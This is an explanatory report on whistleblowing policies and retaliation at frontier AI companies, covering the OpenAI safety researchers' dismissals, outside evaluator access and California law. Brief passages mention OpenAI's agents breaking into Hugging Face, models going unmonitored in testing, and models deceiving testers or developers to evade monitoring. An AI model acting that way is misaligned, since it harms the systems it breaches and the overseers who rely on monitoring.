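The Officer who receives these reports also approves decisions to develop or release models and makes judgement calls on what the policy means. An engineer who reports that a release broke the policy could therefore be reporting it to the person who approved the release. The Officer probably knows the policy better than anyone else, so it makes sense to consult them, but their expertise doesn't justify leaving the decision to them alone.

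What counts as a breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also depends on how much the company has promised. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. A release that fell short of one of those recommendations could worry an engineer without breaching the policy. For concerns other than breaches, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services. The only channel it describes as anonymous is the one for reporting breaches of the policy.

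Staff can report a misleading safety document only if they have seen the evidence behind it. Anthropic shares its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and expects them to object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, it had to share the full reports with all staff who had regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The new minimum of 200 is less than 4% of the 5,300 people it employed in September, so it allows far fewer people to compare the full report with the public one.

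Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that discourages people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any clause it uses must let people disclose that the clause exists, which OpenAI's earlier exit agreements did not allow.

### Reports about senior executives

Both procedures are least clear about reports that concern senior leaders. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, and it may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious, but it does not set out a separate route for complaints about leaders. An investigator normally takes the findings to a manager. A chief executive has no manager except the board, and the policy does not specify who would decide a case about the chief executive.

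OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that a board member or board committee could receive reports. In 2026 the Institute gave the company full marks for having a separate channel for reports about executives. AIWI, however, listed the lack of a separate process as a gap in the January policy. AIWI's assessment seems closer to what an employee would find, because the policy does not list a board member or board committee among the people who can receive a report. A route to the board may exist, but someone who has read only the policy would not know how to use it.

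Anthropic is more specific about reports concerning its Responsible Scaling Officer, which must go to at least one board member. The wording does not require that member to be independent of management, so an executive who sits on the board could receive the report. The promise does not cover reports about other executives, including the chief executive.

### Outside reviews and the main objections

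AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the European Union's whistleblowing directive and the principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Academics, lawyers and whistleblower support groups contributed. AIWI sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary review of the revised policy, found that it addressed eight of the 13 at least in part, including three of the critical ones, and called it the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. Because that count includes partial fixes, OpenAI probably resolved fewer than eight fully. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings, and outsiders cannot tell how much the assessment influenced the revision.

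AIWI said less about Anthropic. It welcomed the company's promise to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews, a promise no other frontier developer had made publicly. It also asked, among other things, how the policy fitted with the unpublished ones and on what legal basis the company described internal reports as protected.

One of the main objections to OpenAI's earlier system was the role of its lawyers. Transformer pointed out that the legal team that handled reports would also have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint to the government. Lawyers are still useful in an investigation because they know how to preserve evidence and can recognise a breach of the law. But their role becomes a problem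 when the reporter's interests diverge from the company's, for example if the reporter loses their job and sues.

The 2026 policy moves the central role to Compliance, which partly answers this objection, but OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department or senior executives. AIWI also notes that OpenAI gives no assurance about attorney-client privilege, a company's right to keep communications with its lawyers secret. If OpenAI claimed privilege over the records of an investigation, an employee fired after reporting a concern could lose evidence they needed in court.

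The objection that the scope is too narrow applies mainly to Anthropic's policy. Limiting a channel to one document lets staff compare what happened with a written commitment. This works well for the engineer, who can point to a promise of ten days' testing, but poorly for a researcher who has a few odd transcripts and suspects that a model is deceiving its testers. OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern would include that suspicion, though only as a matter for review.

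AIWI counted OpenAI's new deadlines among the critical improvements. They appear in the policy only under misconduct, however, so someone who raises an AI safety concern learns that Compliance will follow up at the end of the review but not when the review will end. AIWI also found no commitment to the monthly updates that California's new law requires in some cases.

It is also unclear whether staff could enforce the promises. AIWI warns that a company policy creates legal rights only if it states them clearly and the employment contract does not take them away. It found no binding language of this kind in OpenAI's revision. OpenAI defines retaliation fairly broadly, including deliberate isolation, but excludes honest feedback and performance management. Without some exclusion, nobody who had made a report could receive a poor review, but the exclusion also leaves room for dispute over whether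 a poor review was honest.

For these reasons, AIWI advises people with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before they report internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share alone doesn't show how dangerous internal reporting is. If most people report internally first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting is no more dangerous than going to a regulator. An employer is also unlikely to punish someone for reporting confidentially to a regulator if it doesn't know about the report. The cases do show that many people who used internal channels later alleged retaliation.

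### What other developers have published

Google told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and pointed to its code of conduct. The code describes ways to raise concerns and promises no retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still recorded Google DeepMind as having no public policy, because the detailed rules are in internal documents. Google said those rules covered all five kinds of concern in the survey, required acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, and allowed staff to go to regulators if the company missed a deadline. In 2026 the Institute still gave Google zero out of ten for prompt acknowledgement. Outsiders would need the internal documents to resolve the discrepancy.

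Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not public, though its harassment policy and hotline are. Meta told the Institute that it was preparing a protocol for AI risks, which would let employees report breaches of its safety framework and serious dangers to the public, anonymously if they wished. All reports would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Concerns would therefore reach people with the authority to act on them, but the Chief AI Officer would apparently also receive reports criticising his or her own decisions.

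xAI has published only a statement that employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In its answers to the Institute's 2025 survey, the company put its compliance and legal department in charge of reports and said that its policy explicitly covered breaches of law. It did not select breaches of its own safety framework. An employee there who saw managers cut short a test that only the framework required would have no clear right to use the channel. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity.

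Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report issues or fraud concerns. It is unclear whether "users" includes staff. Neither the Institute's index nor AIWI's comparison of companies covers Microsoft, so there is no comparable assessment of its rules.

| Company | What the public can read | AI safety concerns covered | When the reporter hears back |
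|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Breaches of its safety policy and wider risks | Misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days. AI safety concerns: at the end of the review |
| Anthropic | Policy on one type of breach | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | No set date |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | All five kinds in the 2025 survey, according to Google | Within 7, 30 and 90 days, according to Google |
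| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Protocol in preparation | Not public |
| xAI | Short statement | Breaches of law only, according to xAI | No set date, according to xAI |
| Mistral | Short statement | Not public | Not public |

### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, aimed at the six companies in the table. More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI distinguished two levels of transparency. A company reaches Level 1 when it publishes its whistleblowing policy, including who is protected, who investigates and how long each stage takes. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation, and how many people later left the company after making a report. A company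 that states only that it has a policy and gives a contact address is at Level 0.

When the campaign began, all six companies had reached Level 0, only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2. AIWI applied Level 1 rather loosely, because its description of that level includes a clear statement of enforceable rights and details of the system's independence, and its own review found both missing from OpenAI's three-page policy. The levels measure only how much a company discloses, and AIWI acknowledges that a company could publish a poor policy in full and still reach Level 1.

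The best argument for publishing whistleblowing policies is that employees can then read them without a manager finding out, and can show them to a lawyer before deciding what to do. One insider told AIWI that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. Job applicants can also compare employers. Competitors would learn little from the policies, which describe procedures and contain no model designs or training methods.

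One company reacted by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company, because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI had offered the company support before and after the campaign began. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

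Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more soon, and it published its policy that December. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first major AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is slightly overstated, because California had passed a law in September requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. OpenAI published a longer policy in January, and The Information suggested that the two publications could push other companies to do the same. By June 2026 the other four had not published their policies.

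None of the six had published regular figures on how its system performs. Companies in other industries publish such figures, even though small numbers could help colleagues identify a reporter and a low count is hard to interpret. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has come closest among the AI developers. According to AIWI, the company informally shared some information about use of its channel in an earlier review with METR. Its July 2026 policy requires regular reports to the board but none to the public.

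## How developers have treated people who raised concerns

AI developers do not publish figures on how staff fare after raising a concern, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases. The outcomes in these cases vary. For example, a Microsoft engineer who complained to the US Senate kept his job, while three OpenAI researchers all lost theirs in one afternoon.

### Earlier cases

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, wanted to publish a paper on the risks of AI. AIWI, which has collected such cases, reports that her manager approved the paper, executives then blocked its publication, and Google pushed her out. Google maintained that she had resigned. Some 7,000 people signed an open letter about her treatment, Congress made a formal inquiry, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. The dispute began with the ordinary review of a paper, so a whistleblowing policy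 might not have helped her.

Shane Jones was working at Microsoft when he found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He tried internal channels first, then wrote publicly to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Of the six whistleblowers AIWI names, one still works at the company where they raised concerns, and this must be Jones because the other five have left.

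In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems in a team co-led by Jan Leike. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into alleged leaks. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to its board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this credible.

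Company politics is another possible motive for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. When the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return, and Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy six months after dismissing Aschenbrenner, but the dispute over its exit agreements is a more likely reason for the publication than his case.

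Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at his employer, Tesla, after helping to prevent an accident. AIWI says he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He took Tesla to court twice and won both cases, but he was awarded about £10,000 and is still out of work. His experience would do little to reassure an engineer at a frontier developer who has several hundred thousand dollars in unvested shares.

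Sometimes a company ignores a concern without punishing anyone. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, which cited The New York Times. There is no report that either employee suffered for it, but colleagues who heard the story could reasonably conclude that such warnings are useless.

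### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been trying to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on why companies should preserve this ability, and Wang was a co-author. The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

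Balesni spent part of the summer on a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. It resembled an earlier draft by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

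Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

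Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In July she signed an open letter calling for pacing.

None of the three had hidden their opinions. Mowshowitz reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

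On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the messages the researchers had exchanged with him on Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

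Each of them describes a different explanation:

- Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
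- Balesni says he heard in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and says that she reported it at once and shared it with nobody.

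OpenAI's first statement said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It has since added a little detail. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express published in full, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

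The researchers had published that letter the day before. In it, they addressed OpenAI's board members and safety committees and denied being the source of The Information's article. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and continue to let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

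OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company would express support for them whether or not it meant to follow them.

### Why pretext is hard to prove or disprove

A pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real one. The two sides agree that Korbak used Signal to message Greenblatt, that some of the messages disappeared, and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. They disagree about whether the contacts went beyond what OpenAI had allowed and why OpenAI responded with dismissal.

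A real breach would not settle the second question. A company can enforce a rule that many people break only against someone it already wants to remove. But a person who criticises the company can also break an important rule, and criticism should not make anyone impossible to dismiss. Managers may have had both motives and may not know which was decisive.

The firings may have been a mistake rather than retaliation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as later saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case, OpenAI would have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had leaked, though the firings would have looked much the same to other staff.

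Because the messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many innocent people do use them, but so would someone leaking secrets.

Other evidence could separate the accounts, and most of it is inside the company.

| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers | Public so far |
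|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nobody considered dismissing them before the leak investigation | Managers discussed removing them before the leak | The investigation followed the article, but the three had been pressing the company for months |
| Written reasons | A document from the time that names the information, the rule and the recipient | No such document, or one written after the dismissals | The three say they received nothing in writing |
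| Comparable breaches | Staff who had never criticised OpenAI lost their jobs for the same conduct | Such staff did the same and kept their jobs | OpenAI questioned other employees, but only three dismissals are known |
| Permission | The contacts went beyond what managers had approved | Managers knew what the three were sharing and approved it | Balesni says he had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt |

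Timing is the easiest of these to observe and probably the weakest. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, stressed that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed an accord promising to work with an outside evaluator. That looks bad, but the dismissals also came about a month after a damaging leak, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. People who constantly raise concerns will always have raised one recently, so almost any dismissal will seem to be a response to it.

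Knowing how OpenAI treated comparable breaches would be much more informative. If 40 employees had exchanged disappearing messages with outside researchers and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who had criticised it, chance would be a poor explanation. If it had also dismissed several people who had never criticised it, its account would be far more convincing. These numbers are invented, and only OpenAI could supply the real ones.

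The lack of written reasons counts somewhat against OpenAI, since a company with a specific finding could have told the three privately what it was. Mowshowitz contrasts this with the case of Aschenbrenner, who says that OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. That let him publish a rebuttal and made the company look worse, so OpenAI might have become less forthcoming whether or not it had good reasons this time. Employers also have legitimate grounds for silence, including privacy, possible lawsuits and, in this case, the secrecy of the model designs.

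According to Mowshowitz, most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is better evidence of how far to trust the company's statements than of what was on the phones. On the public evidence, OpenAI has not substantiated its accusation, and the researchers have not shown that their safety work was the reason.

### The inquiry in Congress and new limits on outside contact

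On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they asked 11 groups of questions, due by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer would cover much of the third row of the table, but members of the minority party cannot compel OpenAI to give one. The researchers do not appear to have sued, so no court has ordered OpenAI to hand over its records.

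The researchers feared that OpenAI would retreat from outside scrutiny, and they were partly right. In September Altman had endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will study its models and safeguards. They get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, considerably more than outside testers usually see, but their contact with employees is much more restricted.

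Apollo, which is sending a team of six for four months, has published its terms. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce may also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack.

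The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

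An embedded assessor is therefore not a confidential way for the engineer with the shortened test to raise the concern. Unless the engineer is on the approved list, OpenAI will learn of the approach before the assessor hears the concern. Someone on the list could describe the test to Apollo, which could then look for the logs and publish what it found. This would be slow, but the public would get a finding that did not depend on one employee's word.

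OpenAI has some reason for caution, because six visitors who can question anyone about anything could learn the designs of future models. A leak of that kind started its September investigation. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

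Anthropic handled the same conflict differently. When it gave METR staff access to its offices and internal tools in October, it told employees to share information with METR, except in listed categories such as model architectures. Anthropic researchers can therefore check in advance whether a topic is off limits. The three at OpenAI had asked for rules of this kind. OpenAI's November agreements clarify what the four organisations may do, but they do not cover what employees can safely discuss with anyone else.

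There is little direct evidence of how the dismissals affected other staff. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account may not be representative, because he is a party to the dispute and was describing the people most likely to contact him. But employees who had become afraid would be unlikely to say so publicly, and current OpenAI staff made almost no public comment on the case.

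### Dissent that brought no reported dismissal

In late July of the same summer, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies publicly criticised their employers' course by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support a way of slowing AI development. The number of signatories later rose to nearly 1,400, which Wang guessed was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. OpenAI dismissed her two months after the letter appeared, but there are no reports of any other signatory losing their job.

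Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that his posts had more than 100 million views within days and that several former colleagues supported him. Because Coxon chose to leave, we can learn little from his case about how Anthropic treats critics, but we can learn more from what his colleagues did next.

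Employees discussed Coxon's resignation in group chats, and one wrote that he had only made public what they had all been saying. Some staff then urged executives to pause development, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote under his own name that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also posted warnings. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman quickly agreed. Coxon testified before New York City Council on 5 October, Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

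At the end of September the nonprofit Palisade Research released filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI developers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who was working at OpenAI, saying that the leading developers were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Nanda had signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 and was still at the company more than two years later.

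The interviews do not show how common such views are, or how safe it is to express them. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say and often worked on safety. Anyone who expected trouble at work would probably have declined to appear on camera. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the project, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and the only participant from Anthropic was a former employee.

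Still, this is good evidence that frontier developers tolerate a kind of dissent that would end careers in many industries. An airline pilot who said on film that the airline might kill all its passengers would expect to be grounded. But the tolerance has limits. Hubinger and Nanda gave opinions about AI in general and disclosed nothing confidential, and by mid-September their chief executives were saying similar things. Employers also have little reason to single out someone who signed a letter with a thousand others.

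The three researchers at OpenAI dealt with more sensitive matters, including particular model designs and a particular security failure, and they talked to outsiders who could check the company's claims. Their earlier posts had brought no reported punishment. OpenAI's defenders can cite this as a sign that opinions were not the problem. The same pattern would also appear if a company tolerated general criticism but reacted sharply when staff helped outsiders examine it. The engineer with the shortened test has a specific concern, so Nanda's freedom is only modestly reassuring.

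Retaliation can also take forms that never reach the news. Employees in the filmed interviews said that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. When someone who urged caution is passed over for praise or promotion, it is hard to tell whether the reason is retaliation or less impressive work.

### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers fare in general, using a random sample of 30 from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including intelligence, energy and finance. For each case, Beri and Baker read news reports and interviews and recorded dozens of details.

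Beri and Baker found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts the 17 of 30 cases where they could confirm it, and the upper figure adds the few cases where they could not tell. They calculated the other ranges in the same way.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
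| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Half of these people first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider.

The 60% figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI engineer who raises a concern will face retaliation. Even a random sample of 30 whistleblowers could easily miss the true rate by 15 percentage points or more. A bigger problem is that Beri and Baker sampled from lists of famous whistleblowers, all of whom, they acknowledge, succeeded in getting the information out. Nobody compiles lists of people whose managers agreed with them and promptly fixed the problem, so the sample includes no such cases.

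Publicly known cases can make retaliation look much more common than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees raise serious concerns and 100 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 10%. Dismissals and lawsuits attract reporters, so 30 of those 100 cases become public, compared with only 20 of the other 900. Retaliation then occurred in 30 of the 50 publicly known cases, an apparent rate of 60%.

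The lists of known cases can also understate retaliation. They miss cases where people may have to keep quiet because they signed a settlement or an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one, and cases where people never learn that retaliation was the reason they weren't promoted. On balance, the known cases probably overstate the danger of making an ordinary report, but nobody has the figures to say by how much. The sample also differs from AI developers in that more than half of the cases involved organisations with over 10,000 employees, and 43% involved governments.

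For its more closely related collection, AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous reports to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Besides Gebru, Jones and Krupski, the named whistleblowers are Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Daniel Kokotajlo. AIWI estimates that the OpenAI equity Kokotajlo put at risk was worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

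AIWI does not give a retaliation rate for the six whistleblowers. Three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, one kept his job, and one won in court but cannot find work. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. This may overstate how often disclosures lead to change, because AIWI chose the cases partly to document what whistleblowers achieve, and people whose disclosures changed nothing are less likely to be remembered. AIWI also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the facts.

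One of the anonymous cases closely resembles the engineer's. In April 2025, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. Six of the 16 cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. These companies may have more problems or worse internal channels, but OpenAI also attracts more reporters than any of its rivals.

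Anonymity makes retaliation harder but not impossible. Another case, from February 2026, concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

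## What the law requires and protects

Most American employees, like most of OpenAI's staff, work at will, but whistleblower laws limit an employer's freedom to dismiss them. A company may still dismiss someone who has raised a concern, but not because of the concern. Many cases therefore depend on the employer's motive. The public evidence doesn't settle what OpenAI's motive was for its dismissals of October 2026.

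### How a retaliation claim works

A worker who sues for retaliation usually has to prove that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer took an adverse action such as dismissal or demotion, and that the disclosure helped to cause that action. The employer can then try to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. If it fails, the court decides on a remedy.

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), a California Supreme Court ruling, shows how much depends on the burden of proof, the rule on who has to prove what and how convincingly. According to the ruling, Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in a chain of hardware stores. He said that his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that the stores would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous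 ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but the supervisor kept his job and continued to evaluate Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and his boss recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG did. By then, Lawson had often missed his sales targets and his evaluations had become poor.

A federal trial judge ruled against Lawson because he could not show that the legitimate reason his employer gave for dismissing him was a pretext, as a test from a 1973 discrimination case requires. The California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test for claims under the state's main whistleblower law. The worker has to show only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if legitimate reasons also contributed. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that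 it would have dismissed the worker anyway for independent reasons. The court did not decide whether Lawson should win.

Invented percentages can make the difference clearer, although courts do not use exact ones. Suppose a jury thinks it 60% likely that a report contributed to a dismissal, and 65% likely that the employer would have dismissed the worker anyway. The worker wins under California's rule, because 60% is enough for the first step and 65% falls well short of clear and convincing evidence. Under the 1973 test, the worker could easily lose, because the employer's stated reason was genuine. California's rule makes the company bear most of the uncertainty when managers had two motives and cannot say which was decisive.

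Under the California Labor Code, a worker can sue for damages, and the court can order the employer to pay the worker's legal fees. The employer may also owe the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. For an engineer who has lost $750,000 in unvested equity, the claim for damages matters far more than the penalty. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. An order that kept the engineer in the job could help more than damages two years later, especially if the engineer's visa depends on that job.

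### Dangers that break no law

California's main statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. The report can go to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and it counts even if making such reports is part of the employee's job. An ordinary email to the head of testing can therefore qualify. The statute is more generous than many of the laws that Bommasani and colleagues described, which tend to require an established reporting procedure.

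Section 1102.5 applies only when an employee suspects a violation of a law or rule. In aviation and banking, the rules are detailed enough that most serious dangers involve a violation. AI has far fewer such rules, and a researcher who has a few odd transcripts and suspects that a model deceives its testers may be unable to name one the company has broken. In that case, although section 1102.5 would protect a colleague who reported unpaid overtime, it would not protect the researcher, however serious the danger.

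Lawmakers in some states have chosen to narrow this gap. The general whistleblower statutes of New York and Illinois also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, partly closed the gap for frontier developers. The bill's definitions determine who benefits, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces them in full.

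A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory such as Safe Superintelligence could raise billions and remain below the revenue threshold. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a 40-person laboratory that belongs to a technology giant would exceed it.

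The new protections apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition clearly covers a safety tester, but it excludes a salesperson who overhears managers discussing a falsified test and does not mention contractors.

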